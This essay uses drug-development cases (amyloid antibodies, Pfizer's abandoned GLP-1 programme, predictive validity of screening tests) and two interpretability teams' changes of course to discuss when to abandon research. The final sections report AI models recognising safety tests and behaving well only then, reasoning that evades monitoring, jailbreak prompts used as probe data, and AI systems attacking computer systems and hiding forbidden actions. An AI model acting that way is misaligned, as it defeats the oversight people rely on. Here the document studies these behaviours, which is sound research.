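Costa and Liloia think the amyloid programme has moved from progressive to degenerating. They point to new versions of the theory that blame small toxic clumps of amyloid, assume a very long delay before symptoms, or add tau and inflammation as causes. *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* (Behl, 2024) notes that the theory's founders published reappraisals in 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2016.

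This verdict would have been fair in 2018, but it is too harsh now. The trials of lecanemab and donanemab could have refuted the prediction that clearing plaques would slow decline. The programme has made some progress since 2018, although its supporters now defend a weaker claim than the one they started with.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, saw a problem with using this distinction to make decisions. Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover. The idea that the Earth moves, for example, had been out of favour for many centuries before Copernicus revived it. So a scientist who stays with a degenerating programme isn't necessarily irrational. But if it is reasonable to wait, Feyerabend asked, why not wait a little longer? Lakatos's standard sets no time limit, so scientists can't use it to decide when to leave a programme, only to judge how it is doing.

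Lakatos replied that scientists may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and that journals and funders may refuse to support them. But funders then need to know when to stop. A funder following Lakatos in early 2018 could have defended ending its amyloid work, and would have missed lecanemab. It could equally have defended continuing, and if lecanemab had failed, it could have defended continuing again the year after.

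A kill criterion supplies the time limit that Lakatos left out. The funder has to set that limit based on what it can afford and what else it could support, because the theory doesn't provide one. A funder that reaches its limit can stop paying without claiming that the theory is false, and can start again if someone else finds better evidence.

### Vindication or a poor return

Supporters can point to two large trials with positive results. *Amyloid immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease*, a 2025 article in favour of cautious use, says the antibodies also changed other signs of the disease, including markers of abnormal tau. This would be expected if amyloid comes first and tau follows.

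The benefit to patients is small. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that over 18 months patients on lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB, and those on placebo by 1.66. If decline is steady, patients on the drug were as ill after 18 months as those on placebo were after about 13. Santos and da Silva put the smallest difference that matters to a patient at about 1 point before dementia and 2 points in mild dementia. The differences from placebo, 0.45 points for lecanemab and 0.67 for donanemab, are below both thresholds. However, researchers worked out these thresholds from drugs that treat symptoms, so they may understate the value of a drug that slows the disease.

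Better antibodies may not change this much. Santos and da Silva cite an analysis by Ackley and colleagues that estimates removing 10 centiloids saves about 0.06 points within the length of a trial. At that rate, removing 100 centiloids, about as much as a typical patient has, would save 0.6 points. The estimate assumes that the drugs act only through amyloid. If it is roughly right, the theory can be correct that amyloid contributes to the disease but still be a poor guide to treating people who already have symptoms.

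The benefit might grow over time. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that people who took lecanemab for five years were 36% less likely to progress to the next stage than similar patients in other studies, though those patients may have differed in ways that affected the result. It is safer to compare people who started early with people who first spent 18 months on placebo. After three years, early starters on either drug were still about 30% less likely to have got worse. But Santos and da Silva note that decline among treated patients doesn't slow over the years.

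The harshest recent assessment is Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a summary of an April 2026 review. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies in 20,342 people and found that they made little or no difference to memory or dementia severity. It concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to help patients meaningfully and that research should move to other mechanisms.

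The second part goes beyond the evidence. Of the 17 trials, 15 tested drugs that had failed or left the market (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Four of the seven antibodies cleared plaques poorly or not at all, so an average across all seven can't show what happens when a drug clears them well. Critics of a theory can err by counting failures that never tested it, just as defenders can err by excusing every failure. Still, the benefit isn't large even when the weak antibodies are left out. Regulators have also disagreed about whether the two approved drugs are worth using. The European Medicines Agency first rejected both, then allowed them for a restricted group of patients. England's cost-effectiveness body advised against both in June 2025 and reopened the question in March 2026 after appeals.

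The critics also objected to what the field gave up. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2014) argued that an unproven theory had come to dominate peer review and was holding back alternatives. *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022) suggested that some people wouldn't face the theory's weaknesses because their salaries depended on it. Nobody can say how many years the field lost, because nobody knows what the neglected work would have found.

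In a recent Phase II trial, Biogen's diranersen, which reduces the production of tau, slowed decline by 38% over 96 weeks. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) gives the difference as 1.09 points on the CDR-SB, more than either antibody achieved. This is an early result, higher doses worked less well, and London and Kimmelman warn that large effects in early trials tend to shrink in later ones. A successful tau drug would suggest that the field should have put more money into tau sooner. It wouldn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, which says that amyloid triggers the damage tau causes.

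On balance, the antibody results support the claim that amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's, but they don't justify concentrating so much funding on it. By 2018, after verubecestat and solanezumab had failed in well-designed trials, cutting amyloid's share of the money would probably have been sensible, though ending all amyloid research would have been a mistake.

Lilly is already running the next serious test, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. The trial has a planned enrollment of 2,996 and should have its main data in November 2027. If donanemab clears participants' plaques but they decline as fast as people on placebo, supporters of the amyloid theory won't be able to blame late treatment or the wrong form of amyloid. They could say before the results arrive how small a benefit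 would change their minds.

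## The GLP-1 programme dropped around 1990: early kills that were mistakes

Companies probably kept some amyloid projects going too long. Pfizer made the opposite mistake around 1990, when it dropped its GLP-1 programme even though its own trials had gone well. GLP-1 is the gut hormone that Ozempic and Wegovy imitate. About one in eight American adults now takes a drug of this kind, according to Per Bylund's essay *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*.

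### What Pfizer paid for

After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that prompts the pancreas to release insulin, which lowers blood sugar. *GLP-1*, a history by Daniel Drucker's laboratory, reports that in early cell experiments the hormone triggered insulin release only when sugar levels were high. That made it attractive for type 2 diabetes, because injected insulin works at any sugar level and can push it dangerously low. Two groups showed the effect in animal organs early in 1987, and a third showed it in healthy people that December.

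Pfizer's programme ran through a small company called Metabolic Biosystems. Pink Sheet reported at the time that Pfizer would provide $30 million over five years for work on diabetes and obesity, including drugs that make the body release insulin. Jeffrey Flier of Harvard Medical School co-founded the company. The story of how the programme ended comes from his later journal account, which Bylund quotes.

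Pfizer sponsored human trials, which confirmed that GLP-1 lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. A 1992 study may be part of this work, since it came from the Boston laboratory that had helped discover the hormone. In that study, diabetic patients received GLP-1 through a vein for 30 minutes. Their insulin rose threefold and their blood sugar fell, according to *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*.

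This was good evidence about the biology, but Pfizer didn't yet have a usable drug. GLP-1 lasts only one or two minutes in the blood, so patients needed a continuous drip. *Joel Habener, Svetlana Mojsov, and Lotte Bjerre Knudsen awarded Lasker prize* reports that ordinary injections under the skin gave disappointing results in later studies.

### The decision to stop

Pfizer ended the programme in 1991, and Metabolic Biosystems folded. Flier heard that senior leaders at Pfizer had concluded there would "never be another injectable therapy for diabetes other than insulin", but nobody explained to him how they reached this view.

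Flier had helped found the company and may not have known all of Pfizer's reasons. The hormone's short life in the blood, for example, would have been a good reason to hesitate. But if he is right that Pfizer dropped the programme because of the needles, the trials could hardly have saved it, because no blood-sugar result would have removed that objection. Pfizer could have raised it before paying for any trials. GLP-1 is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and the gut breaks peptides down, so the drug was always most likely to be an injection.

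The people who decided to drop the programme also seem to have been far from the work. Guenzel and Liu's findings on delayed trials are a reason to take such decisions away from a project's sponsors, but the GLP-1 case illustrates the risk in doing so. People with no stake in a project may know little about it and lose nothing by ending it.

The forecast was wrong even for diabetes. The first GLP-1 drug, an injection called exenatide, was approved for type 2 diabetes in April 2005, according to *For Weight Loss*. Ozempic is also a diabetes drug, which counts against Bylund's suggestion that Pfizer may have been right about diabetes and only missed the drug's value to other people.

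Bylund's title exaggerates how long the idea lay idle. Novo Nordisk, a Danish insulin maker, took over the licence in 1992, and by 1995 its scientist Lotte Knudsen was leading a team trying to turn GLP-1 into a drug. The chemistry was hard. Asimov Press' *The Quest for Oral GLP-1s* explains that semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, attaches to a long-lived blood protein, so it lasts long enough for a weekly injection. Pfizer would have faced the same problems, so its withdrawal may have delayed treatment for patients by several years or hardly at all.

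Pfizer itself lost much more. It later developed a GLP-1 pill, danuglipron, but gave it up in April 2025 after a possible case of liver injury in a trial (Reuters, *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron*). It then won a bidding war for Metsera, which had a monthly GLP-1 injection. The investment firm Blackstone is putting $1.5 billion into the injection's Phase III trials (Gardner, 2026, *Blackstone bets $1.5B on Pfizer’s obesity drug*).

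### Would a kill criterion have spared it?

A written kill criterion might have prevented the mistake, but only if Pfizer had picked the right one. The table lists criteria that a sensible company could have written in 1990.

| Stop unless... | Probable outcome |
|---|---|
| GLP-1 lowers blood sugar in people | Continue |
| It works as an ordinary injection | Stop, because the natural hormone breaks down too fast |
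| Someone finds a version that lasts for hours, within five years | Continue, if the team learned of exendin-4 |
| It works as a pill | Stop |
| Few patients feel sick on it | Stop, or come close |
| Human genetics links the target to the disease | Stop |

In the early 1990s, researchers identified exendin-4, a peptide in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. It acts on the same receptor as GLP-1 but lasts longer, two to four hours, and it became the drug exenatide. A team that looked only at its own chemistry might well have missed it.

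Requiring a pill would certainly have ended the programme. The patent review *"Next-in-class" GLP-1R Danuglipron- and Lotiglipron-like Agonists* notes that 20 years after researchers cloned the GLP-1 receptor, nobody had developed a small-molecule pill that activates it. Side effects could also have ended the programme. *For Weight Loss* reports that nausea and vomiting in early trials nearly halted development of this class of drugs, before researchers learned to raise the dose gradually.

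AstraZeneca's review found that projects with genetic support did better, but a GLP-1 team in 1990 could hardly have had such evidence, because researchers didn't clone the GLP-1 receptor until about 1992. Genetic evidence can be a good reason to favour a project even if lacking it isn't a good reason to end one.

The third criterion would have been the most useful, because it addressed the main technical doubt and allowed time to resolve it. Pfizer could also have tested its commercial doubt by asking patients and doctors whether they would accept an injection that worked better than existing pills. But several of the other criteria look just as reasonable without hindsight, so a company that wrote one of them down could still have dropped GLP-1.

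None of them could have accounted for the drug's largest use, treating obesity, because the first report that GLP-1 reduces food intake came in 1996, from experiments in rats. That year Richard DiMarchi and colleagues at Eli Lilly applied for a patent on using such drugs against obesity, but Lilly did nothing with it. DiMarchi recalls the company's reason as "Obesity is not a disease", according to ConscienHealth's *The Patent for GLP-1 in Obesity That No One Cared About* (2025).

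Any project might have uses that nobody has thought of yet, so that possibility can't justify sparing any particular project. It is a better argument for leaving dropped projects in a condition that lets others revive them. Under Pfizer's agreement, the GLP-1 licence stayed with the Boston hospital, and Novo Nordisk could pick it up within about a year. If Pfizer had kept the rights and done nothing with them, its mistake would have been much worse for patients.

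### Why a slightly better test is worth so much

Pfizer followed a gloomy forecast about injections despite promising trial results. How much weight each deserved depends on its predictive validity, which *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) measures as the correlation, across many candidates, between the result of a test and the outcome that matters. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, while one with a correlation of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

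Predictive validity is different from reliability, which means getting the same answer when you repeat a test. A larger sample can make a test more reliable, but the test can still measure the wrong thing.

In Scannell and Bosley's basic model, every candidate has a test score and a true value, both following a bell curve. The company advances candidates that score above some threshold, and those whose true value is high enough succeed. Testing more candidates lets the company set a higher threshold. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between test score and true value by 0.1 can matter more than testing 10 times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many.

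Suppose, for example, that one candidate in 100 is good, meaning its true value is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. If a candidate scores *y* standard deviations above average on a test with correlation *ρ* to true value, its true value has an expected value of *ρy* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²). The table gives the chance that a candidate is good if its score only just puts it in the top 1 in 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000.

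| Candidates tested for each one chosen | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5.3% | 30% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 6.6% | 41% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 8.0% | 52% | 74% |

With a correlation of 0.1, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the chance from 2.5% to only 3.1%. A score in the top 1 in 10,000 is 3.7 standard deviations above average, but the expected true value is only 0.37 above. Most of a high score is luck, so a bigger search mainly finds luckier candidates. Raising the correlation to 0.2 doubles the chance with no extra testing. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates, but less than testing 100 times as many.

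Drug companies run several tests in a row, and each one changes the ratio of good candidates to bad. To calculate the new ratio after each test, Scannell and Bosley multiply the old one by the share of good candidates that pass and divide by the share of bad ones that pass. If one candidate in ten is good, the ratio starts at 1 to 9. A test that passes every good candidate and a third of the bad ones raises the ratio to 1 to 3. If the test also rejects half of the good ones, the ratio rises only to 1 to 6.

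Companies usually judge each test by whether the drug candidates that pass it do well at the next stage, because the final outcome is years away. This can mislead them. If a laboratory test agrees with an animal test but neither closely reflects the disease in people, the laboratory test will look successful until human trials begin.

Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became vastly more efficient at many of the tasks involved. The best tests may have become redundant because they led to good drugs, which left little reason to look for more. Tests for the less tractable diseases stayed in use because they hadn't led to a cure. If so, the average test got worse even as each test got cheaper. This is plausible but hard to check, because few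 companies know the predictive validity of the tests they use now, let alone those used in 1950.

### Why companies manage it badly

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, the 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, estimates that raising the predictive validity of all the work before Phase I from a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering Phase I in a typical large company's pipeline. This figure comes from a model, and the underlying theory suits early research better than clinical trials because it assumes that fewer than about one candidate in ten would work.

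Antibiotics are their clearest historical example. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million against isolated bacterial targets, but found less. Managers could measure that the newer method cost less and tested far more compounds, but they couldn't easily measure its loss of validity.

Even large differences in validity can look unimportant. Statistics textbooks commonly call any correlation between 0.5 and 0.7 "medium", and a company would need results from hundreds of candidates to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7 with confidence. Scannell and colleagues also blame inconsistent terminology and the training of biologists, which they say covers little of this theory.

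They count human judgement as one of the tests. A committee that decides which projects to continue is also scoring candidates, and if its members are careless or biased, its predictive validity can fall far below that of the evidence it reviews. This seems to have happened at Pfizer, where the leadership may have judged the programme poorly despite having decent trials to go on.

Their fairly modest remedy is for a company to split the question of a test's validity into smaller questions, have suitable experts answer them in a consistent format, and check the answers against results. When a company knows very little about its tests, even rough information can be worth collecting.

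### When a bad test is worse than none

The company in the earlier example works on one candidate at a time, and one in ten succeeds. A perfect one-year test, followed by five years of development, cut its average wait for a success from 40 years to 15. The table adds two imperfect tests.

| | Perfect test | Passes a third of the duds | Also rejects half of the good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
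| Candidates tested per success | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Years of testing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Duds that pass | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 18 |
| Years spent developing those duds | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Years spent developing the success | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total wait** | **15** | **30** | **55** |

If the test lets a third of the duds through, the company still does better than with no test, but the wait doubles from 15 years to 30. If the test also rejects half of the good candidates, the company has to test 20 candidates, on average, to get one good one through. This doubles both the time spent testing and the time wasted on duds. The wait rises to 55 years, so the company would do better without the test.

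More generally, if a share *s* of good candidates and a share *f* of duds pass the test, the average wait is 5 + (10 + 45*f*)/*s* years. With *f* at one third, the test saves time only if it keeps at least 71% of the good candidates. If it let no duds through, it could reject nearly 71% of the good ones and still save time. A company therefore needs to know both error rates to tell whether failing early will help, but it can usually observe only one.

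### Why nobody counts false kills

The company with the 55-year wait might think its test was working well. For every 100 candidates, the test passes 5 good ones and 30 duds, so 14% of those that go on to full development succeed, up from 10% without the test. Managers would see that improvement but not the 5 good candidates among the 65 rejects.

The company could find those five only by developing drugs it has already rejected. One reject in 13 is good, so finding a single false kill would take 13 attempts on average, or 65 years of work, and few managers would propose that. Scannell and colleagues point out that across the industry, rejected candidates never enter human trials, so researchers can rarely measure how well a test's scores track the outcome across a representative sample.

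Some false kills are discovered by accident. Another company may develop the same idea, as Novo Nordisk did, or someone inside the company may re-examine a shelved drug, as Chorus did with 4AB, although that drug probably didn't work after all. Guenzel and Liu's result on delayed drugs for rare diseases is a less common kind of evidence, because it points to false kills without anyone having to revive a particular drug.

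We can't tell from the famous cases how common the mistake is. People retell the GLP-1 story because the drugs went on to enormous sales and because Flier was there at the start and could describe it. If Pfizer had dropped a drug that would have helped a few thousand people, and nobody else had picked it up, we wouldn't know about the mistake. The same goes for abandoned research ideas, including ideas about alignment, which generally look like failures until someone revives them.

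Managers have little reason to look for these losses. A company that takes a bad drug into Phase III has to announce the failure, and someone may lose their job over it. When a company stops a good drug early, it saves money that year, and the people who made the decision may have retired before anyone finds out it was wrong.

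## Two interpretability teams that changed course

Alignment teams seldom explain in public why they gave up an idea that hadn't clearly failed. Two teams that study the inner workings of AI models have given such an explanation, one at Google DeepMind in 2025 and the other at Anthropic in 2026. Each moved away from a plan its own members had helped develop.

### What sparse autoencoders were for

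Interpretability researchers try to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal activity. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Those numbers must contain whatever the model has detected about the text, such as its language or the writer's mood, but people can't read this information directly.

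A natural way to start is to look at one number at a time. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes why most researchers gave this up. Single units of a network, called neurons, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The most famous one, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons folds unrelated concepts together, so researchers would have to unfold them first. (Cammarata now rejects this explanation and has gone back to studying neurons directly.)

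A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to do the unfolding. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers called latents, from about 16,000 to a million in the studies below. Only a few latents, perhaps a hundred, are above zero for any one token, and the SAE has to rebuild the original activations from these. Researchers train it to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λL*, where *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt list, *L* is the number of latents in use, and *λ* is the penalty for each latent in use.

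The SAE trains without a list of concepts, but researchers hoped it would give each concept its own latent because that would be the most efficient way to rebuild the activations. Some latents do seem to represent a single concept. One, in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, is active when a text mentions a living room. The most ambitious hope was to get a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts and search it for signs of deception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

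Nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's latents against a correct list. They mostly compared SAEs by how accurately each one rebuilt the activations with a given number of active latents. This score was easy to measure and improve, but its predictive validity was unknown, so a better score might not mean a more useful SAE.

### DeepMind's test

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team then reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as hard as spotting a deceptive model, they should already do something that simpler tools couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the resulting test in a March 2025 post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*.

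The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. The baseline, the simplest existing method that a new one has to beat, was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the results into a score. The weights are fitted to labelled examples. The SAE version did the same with a few latents instead of all the activations. The team expected the SAE version to do no better on familiar prompts but hoped it would do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe that uses only a few concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

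They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for checking performance on similar prompts and 3,850 for checking it on unfamiliar ones. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, for example by asking it to play a character. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar set used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as asking for synonyms.

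The scores below are the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The model was the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | 0.998 | About 0.95 |
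| The same, with an SAE further trained on chats | 0.998 | About 0.96 |
| Probe on about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| Probe on one latent | Much worse | Worse, though close in some cases |

The second and third rows are the linear probe's scores minus the gaps that Smith and colleagues reported. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the rebuilt activations would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The SAE evidently discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but a lot on unfamiliar ones.

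The third row comes from the team's second attempt with SAEs. After disappointing early results, they suspected that their SAEs had missed concepts specific to conversations because they hadn't trained them on the model's own chats. They trained new SAEs on chats and gave the old ones extra training. Both approaches improved the single-latent and few-latent probes, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Like Lilly's explanation for solanezumab's first failure, the team's explanation led to a new test that could fail, and the results went against it.

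### Whether the test was fair

The experiment favoured the linear probe in one respect, because both methods trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean. When the team looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best was a latent for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation, so the team cleaned the data. Without the SAE's help, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

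A commenter on the post raised a deeper objection. A linear probe is close to the ideal tool if you already have a well-defined concept and clean labelled examples. The SAE's latents contain less information than the activations, so a probe built on them starts at a disadvantage. It could do better only if the model's own concepts happened to match the labelled ones. Suppose the model uses a concept that overlaps with harmful intent 98% of the time. A latent for that concept would describe the model accurately but detect harmful intent slightly less well. The commenter thought it would count more against SAEs if they couldn't help predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

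Smith and colleagues accepted part of this. They said they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or their SAEs may have failed to learn it properly. The first would be a problem with the method, or perhaps just with the choice of task, while better training might fix the second.

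DeepMind's result is weak evidence about whether models contain concepts that an SAE could find. It is better evidence about whether the SAEs available in 2025 were useful for catching harmful prompts, the kind of job the team wanted them for. Pfizer's reviewers had the same problem interpreting drug trials that failed without showing whether the drug had reached its target.

### The same question on 113 datasets

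Results from a single task may be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 labelled text datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. They mainly used Gemma 2 and repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1.

To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on a validation set and then uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the choices would improve the researcher's results. With plenty of clean data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding a choice can hurt because a method sometimes does best on the validation set by luck.

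They hadn't expected SAEs to win under such easy conditions, so they also tried four harder ones.

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels randomly flipped | No average gain |
| Changed text | Eight datasets with, for example, the language altered | Often worse than a simple probe |

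The latent for living rooms illustrates the last result. It scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences that mention a living room, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was detecting the English phrase rather than mentions of living rooms in general.

Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' early findings had looked better for SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse when both could use every token in a prompt instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token, their win rate against a last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The team drew 60 datasets for this comparison, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46,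 so the results probably depend on a few cases.

An SAE latent also seemed to find errors in CoLA, a well-known grammar test, because it kept flagging ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But an ordinary probe trained on the same data picked out many of the same errors. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that even in their own work, early results favouring SAEs were "later overturned when proper baselines were considered". This is slightly too harsh on SAEs in the grammar case, because on the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was clearly more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels.

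The team had published a more favourable account a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), a follow-up post, described the results as "now substantially more negative". The team also compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing under normal conditions. Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately, but this didn't seem to improve probing under difficult conditions. The field had been improving reconstruction accuracy, which was a poor guide to usefulness, at least for probing. Antibiotic researchers had made much the same mistake with mass testing.

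### What DeepMind stopped and kept

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They stopped trying to build better SAEs but kept using existing ones as a tool. They didn't tell others to stop, though they suspected the field had invested too much in SAEs. They turned to comparing different versions of a model, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

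They called their own results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They changed course because other groups had also reported failures at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior, while the successes tended to come from rather artificial tasks. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where SAEs beat other methods.

A made-up example shows how several weak results can add up. Suppose the team started out 50% confident that SAEs would transform interpretability. If that belief is right, an SAE has a 50% chance of beating the baseline on any given task, and if it is wrong, a 10% chance. One failure lowers the team's confidence to 36%, and four lower it to 9%.

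The real failures were less independent than this. Three members of DeepMind's team had helped write two of the three outside studies that the post cited for its negative results, and much of the work used the same SAEs on the same model. If the two probing studies counted as one failure, the confidence would be 15%, which is still low enough to justify moving most of a team, though perhaps not everyone in the field.

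The team's decision applied only "for the moment", and it said it might return to SAEs if it found an especially promising direction or if someone made significant progress on their main flaws. It didn't set a date to review the decision or say how it would measure progress, so it's hard to say what would count as significant. DeepMind had already published its trained SAEs under the name Gemma Scope, and it announced a second collection in December 2025. Other researchers could therefore continue the work without asking anyone, much as Novo Nordisk took over GLP-1.

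### Proxy tasks and a two-week limit

The same team described a much wider change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had given up their goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, which meant explaining everything a model computes. Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, the team's leader, and summarised him as believing that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead". Nanda and colleagues are more cautious in writing, where they say they can't rule out reaching the old goal with more time and want it to remain one bet among several.

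They now want each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Success on a good proxy task would change your mind about whether you had got closer to the goal. They think they handled their SAE work badly by this standard. In the six months after the paper that prompted their interest, they learned little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped, because they were measuring how well SAEs reconstructed activations and nobody could say how small the error had to be.

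Their main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the activations from a single pair of prompts. SAEs didn't produce a better one, although people had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts, among other things.

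DeepMind's team adopted time limits for open-ended work. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance, and the team aims for two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on. They may extend the period once, again with a fixed limit.

This comes close to a kill criterion, since it sets a date and a consequence. But the team also tells readers they can treat the limit as a "check in after two weeks" and carry on if they have ideas or see signs of progress. Most researchers who want to continue can find a sign of progress. The rule mainly ensures that someone decides whether to continue, which is useful because a project can otherwise drift for months.

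### Objections to the new approach

Some replies warned, in effect, about false kills. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and that their own members disagree about it. Judging from experience, they answer that curiosity-driven work attracts more researchers than it should, and that people more often stay too long with a bad idea than leave a good one too early. They may well be right, but false kills are as easy to miss in research as in drug development.

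Nanda and colleagues themselves describe a project that a strict time limit would have endangered. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is. They explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. That finding suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. With a limit of two weeks and one extension of similar length, they might have stopped before finding it. Nanda and colleagues think looser rules suit Lindsey's team because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find. Few researchers would say that their own judgement is below average, so it could be hard to limit this exception to the teams it suits.

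Another commenter doubted that a method's success on today's models is much evidence of how it will perform on future ones. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. A more capable model might detect this, in which case a proxy task would favour a method that stops working when it is most needed. The commenter preferred to build artificial models that already have the expected future problem. Nanda replied that a real model with the problem is better evidence when one exists.

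*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later review, supports the change but warns that the harder people work to improve a score, the less it may track what they care about. Nanda and colleagues give their own example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do well in tests but fail against real deception. Researchers had also worked hard to improve the reconstruction score, so replacing it with another number doesn't remove the risk, but a practical task makes a failure easier to recognise.

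### Anthropic's reasons

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team also announced that it had changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old aim as fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and explaining how they work together. Over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in what it writes and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing some basic science.

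Lindsey gives several reasons, which would justify different decisions. One is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. This is the only reason that would count against the old plan even if the team had no other work to pursue.

The most detailed reasons concern new needs. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking", and Lindsey's team has put considerable work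 into investigating them.

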